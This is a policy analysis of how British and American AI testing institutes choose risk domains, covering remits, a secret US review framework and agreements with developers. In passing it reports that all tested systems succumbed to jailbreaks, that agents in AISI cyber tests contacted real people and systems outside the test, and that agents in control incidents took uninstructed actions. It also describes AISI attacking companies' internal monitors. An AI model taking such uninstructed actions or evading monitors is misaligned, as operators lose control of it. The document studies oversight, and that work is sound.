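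Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, links secrecy and neglect more closely. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), he comments on the president's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, and the role of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Toh thinks these appointments show an administration treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He said officials should explain such decisions "in the public eye" and are not doing so.

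The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the American centre. Others argue that officials who work closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. That might help a centre with such a small budget, but it doesn't address Toh's concern, because a richer centre could be just as secretive. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role is left for government testing now that the largest companies are setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators.

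Britain is a useful check on Toh's argument, because AISI has kept publishing since it was given a security remit in February 2025. Onwurah told Narayan that in AISI's December 2025 report every system had succumbed to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), an embarrassing result for the companies. So a security remit doesn't by itself make a tester secretive, and the American silence must have some further cause, such as who now directs the work. Toh's point about appointments fits that explanation.

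His claim that secrecy hides other risks is harder for outsiders to judge. If the American centre listed the domains it had tested, even without technical detail, readers could see whether they included privacy and discrimination. If they did not, the gap would come from the centre's instructions, and publishing more results would not fill it.

### A new law and a single regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law does too little to protect people's rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy when AI harms them. It published its conclusions on 14 September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee credited the government with "important steps to reduce some risks, especially around national security", so it was not criticising how well AISI does its present job.

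In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights mainly faults the timing of the law and regulators' lack of power. It explains that the relevant laws apply mostly when somebody puts a system to use, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators can't test a system before its release or block the release.

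The committee therefore wants a dedicated AI Bill that sorts systems by risk. Everyone in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisation using it, would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. Systems with a high risk of harm would need approval in advance, and some uses would be illegal. A single independent statutory body would monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish offenders. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), three lawyers at Brabners, write in *AI & Human Rights* that the body could also test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

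Prior approval would change more than giving AISI more tests to run. If ministers simply told AISI to test for discrimination, a company that feared the result could decline, whereas under prior approval it could not sell the system if it refused the test.

The committee also addressed discrimination and loss of control together. Its proposed bans cover both AI that infers people's emotions and the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread, serious harm, including by escaping human control, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. One law can cover both, although its enforcement would still need funding.

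Ludlam and colleagues doubt that one body could know enough about every sector, since AI in a hospital raises different problems from AI in a law firm. They add that developers keep updating AI after release, which makes it awkward to regulate as a finished product. At least 13 existing regulators already have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators who gave evidence in February 2026 warned that legal powers alone would not be enough, and wanted closer cooperation and more money. A new regulator with a small budget could end up like the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which is responsible for a harm but unable to do much about it.

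Narayan had already rejected part of the committee's case at his hearing in February. He said that AISI's access to models before release was unparalleled in the world and that he saw no reason to change its design to improve that access, though he would keep the question under review. That is a fair defence of the voluntary system for the tests AISI already runs.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill. Its reply to the committee was due by 14 November 2026. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* states that the deadline passed "with no commitments", and the campaign group has joined others in writing to the Prime Minister. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, had already accused ministers of lacking urgency. In TRT Haber's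 *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, he argues that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means noticing the growing risks too late.

The critics want different reforms. Birtwistle regretted that AISI had dropped bias from its remit, but he also told the committee that developers need legal obligations and that regulators should be able to remove products from the market. Hickok defends the American centre as a civilian body and wants the government to build on it. Khlaaf wants evaluators whom the companies can't influence, which would be the hardest demand for either institute to meet because both rely on the companies' consent.

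There is a reasonable case against returning discrimination to AISI's remit. Narayan said that the change of name probably helped the institute recruit certain kinds of people, and that its new leaders had experience of national security assessments. Such people may be very good at judging a weapons threat. But someone testing a hiring tool needs to know which differences in treatment the law allows an employer to justify and what the job requires, and an equality regulator knows more about both.

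But a new regulator might need years to match AISI's engineers and its early access to models. The regulator could instead design the test and interpret the result while AISI runs it. This would not be entirely new, since AISI already talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about online safety. The arrangement would still need either the developer's consent or an Act of Parliament.

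## The American dispute over security agencies and secret results

British critics mostly want AISI, or a new regulator, to examine more kinds of harm. The argument in Washington since June 2026 has been about which officials should run the tests and who should see the results. That argument also affects which harms are tested, because the security agencies took on only cyber testing, not the biological and chemical testing that is also in the American centre's remit.

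The emphasis had begun to shift before that. On 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) presented the centre's work under five headings: the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. None of them was a class of harm. The centre's formal tasks still included the three domains, so the headings are evidence only of what its managers chose to stress.

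### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a new way of reviewing advanced models.

Their first job was to build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. It measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set the threshold a model must pass to become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science and technology adviser, CISA and the Department of War. NIST, the parent of the civilian testing centre, is listed as a body to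 consult on the design of the process, but not on individual designations.

The second job was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose those partners. A company that offers only a week of access has still taken part. This period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

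Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump repealed, required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. Under the new order, they are free to decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

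Biology and chemistry don't appear in section 3. As the order is worded, a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was poor at breaking into networks would fall below the threshold, and the framework would give the government no early look at it.

Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly welcomed the order, noticed this at once. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien, collects their comments. Theo Bearman calls the focus on cyber "understandable" but wants the designation to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research on its own. Otherwise, he argues, the government may not see those dangers before they materialise. Joe O'Brien adds that companies use their most capable models internally first and may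 never release some of them, so the NSA should test internal models too.

The order set a deadline and a threshold for cyber testing and backed it with the NSA's authority. It left biology and chemistry testing with the civilian centre but made no similar provisions for them.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials told a handful of technology companies that it would not be published, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

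Outsiders therefore know about the framework only from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that "state of the art" has no clear definition.

If that account is right, the framework leaves out open models, which the order did not, and it refers to "national security risks", a wider phrase than the order's "advanced cyber capabilities". The framework's text would show whether the agencies meant to include biology and chemistry again or were just using a general phrase for cyber attacks.

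Leaving out open models makes some sense for the Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government, which China does not care about. The government can still download and test an open model after its release. But the exclusion gives up the chance to test open models, including American ones, before release, the only time a bad result could stop it.

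Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that knows roughly where the threshold lies can plan a release around it, while a small company without that information has to guess. Companies that officials did not brief may decline to volunteer for testing because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, leaving the government with fewer models to test.

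Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raises the possibility that the framework would mirror the evaluations already under way, in which case companies that already worked with CAISI would have noticed little change. But in September, people who had dealt with the White House told Axios, for a second *Scoop* (2026), that they still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models, or how officials would define a covered model.

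### What the centre stopped publishing

In the week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The article, reproduced in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. The White House had also made CAISI take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

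Five months later the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is not literally true. The centre's news list, which NIST still had online in late November, and a NIST bulletin show several publications after the June instruction.

| Date (2026) | Publication | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | CAISI |
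| 23 July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | CAISI and AISI |
| After 14 August | Item on GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai | CAISI |
| 16 October | Guidance on incidents during AI training and evaluation | CAISSI, NSA and CISA |
| 2 November | Report of a May workshop on managing AI incidents | NIST |

CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Any halt on publishing about Chinese models therefore lasted at most a little over six weeks and ended before the framework was due. Either officials relaxed the instruction or they had never meant it to cover Chinese models.

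The list has no separate assessment of an American model from after June or from the previous twelve months. The two reports that look like exceptions cover joint pre-deployment tests with the British institute and date from when the American body was still called the AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI had not been regularly publishing reports on American models before the June instruction, so the instruction did not end such a series, though it may have prevented one.

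Reports on Chinese models still include American ones for comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) even gives average scores for the most capable American models with their safeguards switched off. In July, officials were evidently willing to publish some cyber results for American models, at least in a report whose main finding was that a Chinese model lagged behind them.

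Censorship does seem to have disappeared from CAISI's findings on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed it among the risks of an earlier group of models, but the key findings on GLM-5.2 cover only general ability, cyber attacks, biological questions and resistance to manipulation by outsiders. The Kimi K3 report covers only cyber, but the testers said they ran a selective set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. That makes the report weak evidence of a change in policy, and the GLM-5.2 summary is better evidence.

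The October guidance goes beyond the three domains. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which CAISSI wrote with the NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that use AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. Examples include unauthorised financial transactions and messages to outsiders. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition leaves out cases where an attacker tricked the agent or planted a backdoor, because the agent was then following somebody's instructions.

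This is loss of control, which the Commerce Department's examples leave out. The guidance tells companies how to monitor for it, contain it and report it to the government, but does not commit CAISSI to testing any model for it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) shows that the November report came from NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme, so the report is weaker evidence that the centre is still active.

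### Directors and the White House

The centre had little settled leadership in these months. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials thought the White House forced out the director, Collin Burns, in April because of its feud with Anthropic, his former employer. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, later sent the Commerce Department a letter asking why the White House had "ousted" both Burns and his successor, Chris Fall, although elsewhere in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned. The White House reportedly asked Burns to leave, but there is no such report about Fall.

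Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now answer informally to the White House. The story does not name the White House office involved, and the centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department. Critics quoted in the story fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of an altered finding, though an informal arrangement would make one difficult to trace.

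Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October, is another sign of where authority has moved, because it reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists two leaders besides Clayton and Michael: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the leaders is from the Commerce Department or NIST. Ferguson's ordinary work, protecting consumers, covers harms other than attacks, but Trump did not assign the force any testing.

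### Security officials and the defenders of a civilian tester

Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to weigh more heavily in model evaluation, and the order was a victory for both. The Wall Street Journal reported their aim but not their reasoning, so their case has to be inferred from the order. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a network could help attackers, particularly before the weaknesses it found are fixed. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and fixing such weaknesses. Bessent had an obvious interest, because banks were among the first to worry about Mythos.

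This is a strong argument for keeping the tasks and the unrepaired weaknesses secret, but it doesn't justify stopping every assessment, because CAISI mostly publishes overall scores, which are of little use to an attacker. Some administration officials complained instead that the order told a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 30 June. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praises the NSA's expertise and wants it to work with CAISI, which he says should publish "to the extent possible". He argues that public findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and he cites the security flaws CAISI found in DeepSeek's models. The July reports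 gave him much of what he wanted, although there is no sign that his letter caused them.

Khanna's letter of 13 August to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), is narrower than the other letter because he asks only about Chinese models. It is also wider because he asks whether CAISI will test them for propaganda, disinformation and censorship, and objects that it no longer publishes such results. Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to do this research and to publish "as appropriate", so leaving the results out does not strictly breach the plan. Neither letter covers discrimination or whether American models manipulate their users. The members of Congress who defended CAISI in the summer were not asking it to examine a wider range of harms at home.

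OpenAI also took CAISI's side. In June the company called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI had worked with the centre since the Biden administration and had reason to prefer a familiar partner to security officials who might judge a model too dangerous and delay it. Lehane may be right about the quality of the tests, but his praise is not independent evidence of it.

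The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is more concerned with errors. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which are not yet public.

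Liu's plan would probably make the designations more reliable. But the results would stay secret, because the assessors would work inside the classified system, and the benchmark would still cover only cyber. The research centres also rely on the defence department for much of their work, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Bearman suggests giving qualified outside evaluators access to models under agreed standards, which has a better chance of bringing in people who would test for something other than cyber.

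### The fear of a hidden licence

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar, opposed heavy testing, whoever ran it. He and other White House advisers warned that an overzealous process could slow the release of models and hinder innovation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors that was more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

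Section 3 expressly rules out a licence, so Thierer's charge depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The Commerce Department set a precedent in June when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how that decision may affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme. A company that has watched a competitor lose a product might well see a request for 30 days' access as an order. Because the framework is secret, the company also can't tell what would satisfy the government.

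There is less evidence for Sacks's own worry. None of the reports on the framework names a model that the review delayed, and 30 days is short compared with the months companies spend developing a model. Bearman thinks the window may be too short, and he cites outside evaluators who could not reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Both men could be right if a longer review found more dangers but also cost companies more. Publishing the criteria would help with Sacks's worry without shortening any test, because companies could predict which models would need one.

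Because the framework is secret, free-market critics and advocates of more testing both want it published, though they would disagree about its contents.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could fix the centre's domains in law, but by the summer of 2026 it had not done so.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would authorise $100 million for the centre, was still a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before a bill is formally introduced, when the Congressional Research Service described it on 9 July. According to that summary, the draft would provide for transparency and assessment frameworks and for security testing of frontier models. The summary lists no testing domains, so it does not show whether the draft would protect or expand biological or chemical testing.

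The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the centre's responsibilities into law with a smaller budget, had not passed by July either. Such a law would protect publication only if it required the centre to publish, and if it kept the present remit, it would still leave out the harms that the remit excludes now.

A third proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment. It is the only one of the three that the Congressional Research Service describes as mandating such tests. As its title suggests, it focuses on discrimination rather than weapons or hackers. In July it too was only a proposal.

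### Which domains an outsider can identify

Anyone can read in section 3 of the public order that the NSA's classified benchmark measures cyber capabilities, but outsiders cannot learn which ones. Finding flaws in software and moving through a hospital's network after getting in would both count as "advanced cyber capabilities", yet testing a model on the first would give little information about whether it can do the second. The threshold and the list of designated models are also secret, as Fortune (2026) reported in August.

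The order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Budd took this to mean that the director decides what to share, while the Federation of American Scientists took it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The second reading fits the rest of the order's paragraph better, but under it the order does not specify who decides what researchers may see.

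Biology and chemistry are harder to follow. The centre's web page still names both, and the GLM-5.2 report compares how many sensitive biological questions the Chinese and American models refused. Scale AI published the DualChem results on chemistry in the autumn. In the White House accord of 29 September, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the companies agreed to run internal controls for areas "like cyber security, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to hire an outside auditor to check that they work. Such an audit does not necessarily include testing the model, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord. Official documents still name all three domains, but only cyber has a new government testing process.

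An outsider usually can't tell whether the government tested an American model for biological risk before its release. If no result is published, there may have been no test, the NSA or another agency may have run one and classified the result, or CAISI may have run one and promised the company not to disclose anything. The order provides for "appropriate confidentiality" and nondisclosure terms to protect developers. If CAISI made such a promise, declassifying the government's files would not be enough to make the result public, because the company would also have to agree.

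## How agreements with developers fix the scope of a test

Before a test, an institute and a developer have to agree on confidentiality, which model the testers will see, which safeguards will be in place and how long the testers will have access. By then a minister has set the institute's remit, and its managers have chosen which tests to prepare. A risk domain can drop out at any of these stages, often without anyone refusing to test for it.

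An institute that tried to test whether a new chatbot makes lonely people emotionally dependent on it would face obstacles at nearly every stage, while a cyber test of the same chatbot would face few.

### From the remit to a list of tests

Neither remit gives emotional dependence as an example. The lists are open-ended, so a director could still add it, but would probably have to take money from a domain that ministers had named.

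The director would also need people who know how to run the test. In early 2025 DSIT, the British technology department, invited suppliers of frontier model evaluations to a meeting on 6 February. The nine headings in its notice included chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, criminal misuse, "Persuasion and Deception" and "Wider Societal Impacts of AI". A firm that could test for emotional dependence might have applied under persuasion or societal impacts. Eight days after the meeting, Kyle announced the security remit and the criminal misuse team. Officials had evidently been preparing for that team, since they were already looking for suppliers. The notice is evidence only of what the department was interested in buying.

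The American centre depends on other agencies for some of its expertise. Under the memorandum that the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) signed with the Commerce Department, national laboratory staff do joint AI work at the direction of the energy department or its nuclear weapons agency, and only as far as the laboratories' contracts allow. The centre therefore can't order them to examine what information a model can give about nuclear weapons. If the laboratories need their specialists elsewhere, the test has to wait, even if the developer has agreed to it.

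### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set up a framework for access to "major new models" before and after release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate and reduce safety risks. NIST expected this work to cover "a range of risk areas" but did not list them, so the institute could have included a test for emotional dependence.

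The memoranda were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. SC Media reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's agreement and thought it important that testing happen "at the national level". He didn't give his reasons, but a company that sells across the country has an interest in dealing with one federal tester instead of several state ones.

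Lutnick gave the centre new instructions in June 2025, and the White House added more in the AI Action Plan a month later. According to NIST, the centre had renegotiated its older partnerships to match both by May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing", under updated memoranda.

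Neither the old memoranda nor the new ones are public, so outsiders can only compare the announcements. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks in a range of areas, and in 2026 about "national security-related capabilities and risks". The scope appears to have narrowed, as Lutnick's instructions would suggest, but the memoranda may differ less than the announcements, which press officers wrote under two different presidents. Two people familiar with the centre's role told Transformer in July 2026 that it was continuing its testing and research as before.

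The government appears to have started the change, since it issued new instructions and the agreements followed. There is no published account of OpenAI or Anthropic asking for a narrower list. It is harder to tell how large the change was.

The agreements of 5 May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They too cover models before and after release. By then the centre had evaluated some advanced models that the companies had not yet released, so it sometimes gets the early look that Joe O'Brien had wanted the NSA to have. NIST wrote that officials had drafted the agreements with the "flexibility" to respond quickly to advances in AI. That flexibility could let the centre add a domain without a new signature or drop one without telling anybody.

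Microsoft described its agreement in more detail than the government did. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company will work with NIST on adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse it and ways it can fail. The two will develop shared datasets and procedures that make these assessments easier to repeat. The work also builds on Microsoft's tools for detecting compromised models, which fits the centre's task of looking for backdoors.

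### The announcement that the White House had taken down

The Commerce Department's announcement of the May agreements stayed on its website for less than a week. On 11 May Courtney Rozen of Reuters found an error message in its place, and the link later led to the centre's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately replied when Reuters asked about it.

The centre's staff were told to take the page down but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. In June the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Hindustan Times carried, reported that the order came from White House officials, who wanted the announcement gone while they completed the executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The article relies on unnamed people and doesn't identify the officials. It mentions Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, only in connection with the later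 halt on publishing assessments, so there is no good evidence that he personally ordered the removal.

The administration was still arguing about the order in May. A draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web, but Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he worried that the order could weaken America's advantage in AI. The version he signed on 2 June gave NIST only a consulting role. News that CAISI, a civilian centre, had just signed up three large companies would have been awkward for officials who wanted the security agencies to lead, though that is a guess about their motive.

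The agreements seem to have survived, since the centre went on evaluating models, and NIST's copy of the announcement has also survived. But although the centre had negotiated the agreements, it could not decide for itself whether to keep the news of them online. A company thinking of signing would have reason to ask who it would be dealing with.

### The British memoranda

In late 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, told a parliamentary committee that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". The memoranda her successors have since published with individual companies use much more cautious language about testing.

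The memoranda mostly concern growth and public services, and each has only a short passage on AISI. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, described the Google DeepMind deal as focused on science and clean energy.

Anthropic's agreement with the UK government dates from 13 February 2025. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the technology department will "continue their research collaboration" through AISI to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks. The memorandum doesn't specify when AISI gets access to a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would keep working with the institute to "research and evaluate AI capabilities", according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and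 teams up with Anthropic*. He didn't mention access before release either.

OpenAI committed to even less in July. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to improve their understanding of capabilities and security risks. These efforts "may include" a programme for sharing technical information with AISI, safety research, and work on safeguards.

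Google DeepMind promised the most, in December 2025. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company gives AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for joint research on safety, security and societal resilience. The company and AISI will also exchange information on economic effects and on signs that AI progress is speeding up. "Priority" suggests that AISI will get access before most others, but the memorandum doesn't specify how early, and it doesn't mention reduced safeguards.

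None of these three memoranda is legally binding, and none seems to govern testing. Isaac and Larter (2025) of Google DeepMind write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the company's most capable models since November 2023, and that the new deal broadens the partnership "from testing" into research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also separates testing from research, and presents a research memorandum as one part of the government's wider partnership with the company. The terms for testing are therefore probably in an earlier arrangement. The OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda also refer to existing partnerships with AISI.

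AISI also made an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the agreement covers methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and research on how people talk to chatbots. Microsoft says its new agreements in the UK and US include joint work to test its frontier models, but it does not promise AISI access before release.

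| Agreement | Access to models | Research topics made public | Full text public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | No |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | No term | Capabilities and security risks | Yes |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | No term | Possible work on safety and safeguards | Yes |
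| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access", no dates | Safety, security, societal resilience, economic effects | Yes, except AISI's own research memorandum |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Before and after release | "Targeted research"; for Microsoft, adversarial assessments | No |
| UK with Microsoft, May 2026 | Joint testing, timing not given | High-risk capabilities, safeguards, chatbots in sensitive contexts | No |

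The American announcements are clearer than the British memoranda about access to models before release. But the UK AISI's testing evidently doesn't depend on the memoranda that ministers publish, so this difference doesn't show that the Americans see more models.

Companies also help fund AISI's research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, AISI's international programme on keeping advanced AI under control, and that Microsoft has also promised support. The pledges are separate from any testing agreement, and there is no sign that they have affected a test. Still, AISI tests the models of companies that help to pay for one of its main programmes. Heidy Khlaaf, who wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships, would presumably dislike this arrangement.

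### Social and emotional effects

Two of the British partnerships come close to including a test for emotional dependence. Isaac and Larter list "socioaffective misalignment" among the topics that Google DeepMind will study with AISI, meaning that a model acts against people's wellbeing even though it follows instructions correctly. An example might be a chatbot that keeps a grieving user talking all night because the user asked it for company.

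UK AI Security Institute (AISI) staff announced the same partnership on their website without mentioning emotional harm. They listed the monitoring of models' written reasoning, which Isaac and Larter also mention, and the study of AI's effect on the economy. They called these areas "initial" and introduced them with "include", so the omission doesn't prove that AISI rejected the topic. Still, a company named emotional harm as a research topic and the public tester did not, which suggests that companies aren't always the ones trying to shorten the list.

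AISI's partnership with Microsoft includes research on "how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts". Neither Microsoft nor AISI explains which contexts count as sensitive. The term probably covers conversations about suicide or illness, and it might also cover conversations about an election.

Both partnerships treat emotional effects as a research topic. Researchers can study last year's model, publish a paper a year later and never examine the next release. A pre-deployment test would have to examine an unreleased model early enough for the company to change it. Neither Google DeepMind nor Microsoft has publicly promised such a test for emotional effects. The public accounts of the American agreements do not mention these effects, although Microsoft's phrase "unexpected behaviors" is broad enough to cover them.

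### Which version of the model

Once a company agrees to a test, the testers need a suitable version of the model. In AISI's July 2026 cyber tests, staff gave AI agents internet access and switched off the classifiers, the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block hacking requests. They wanted to measure the most the models could do, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Some of the agents contacted real people and systems outside the test, and a developer could reasonably cite that as a reason to refuse the next time a tester asks for the same conditions.

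An institute usually needs the company's cooperation to remove a closed model's filters, because the model runs on the company's computers. The centre says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't, or that some tests don't need such models. An institute with only the finished product could get repeated refusals in a biological test.

An agreement that provides for models with reduced safeguards is well suited to weapons tests but of little help in testing for emotional dependence. Whether people grow attached to a chatbot probably depends on its tone, its memory of earlier conversations and how often the app prompts them to come back. Those are features of the product, and the company may still be changing them a week before launch. To test for discrimination, testers would want both the model with reduced safeguards and the finished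 product, since the company's own chatbot might refuse to rank job applicants while another firm's recruitment software, built on the same model, ranks them.

eWEEK points out that any future legal requirement would also have to settle whether a test covers only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and permission to act. A company could satisfy a loosely worded agreement by handing over the model alone, and AISI would then learn less about loss of control.

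Some companies have given testers access to more than a model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI. Because customers never see those monitors, AISI could hardly have tested them without the companies' help. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, refers to "developer-provided deep system access" in AISI's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards. Both examples concern security or control. No company has reported giving this kind of access for a test of emotional harm, so it is unclear how far it would extend to one.

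Open-weight models are the exception, because testers can download them and remove the safeguards themselves. But AISI and CAISI still had to shorten their list of tests for Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it.

### How much time

None of the published memoranda sets a number of days for a test. The 36 months in Google DeepMind's memorandum is how long the agreement itself lasts. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, but only for testing cyber capabilities and only for companies that volunteer.

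A short testing window suits some domains better than others. AISI carried out the 122 runs in its July cyber tests in four days, from the 25th to the 28th. A test for emotional dependence would need several hundred volunteers, half using the new chatbot for perhaps a month and half using something else, followed by interviews or questionnaires. If testers get the model two weeks before launch, the cyber team can finish but the other team can't even complete its recruitment, so emotional dependence goes untested without anyone deciding to leave it out.

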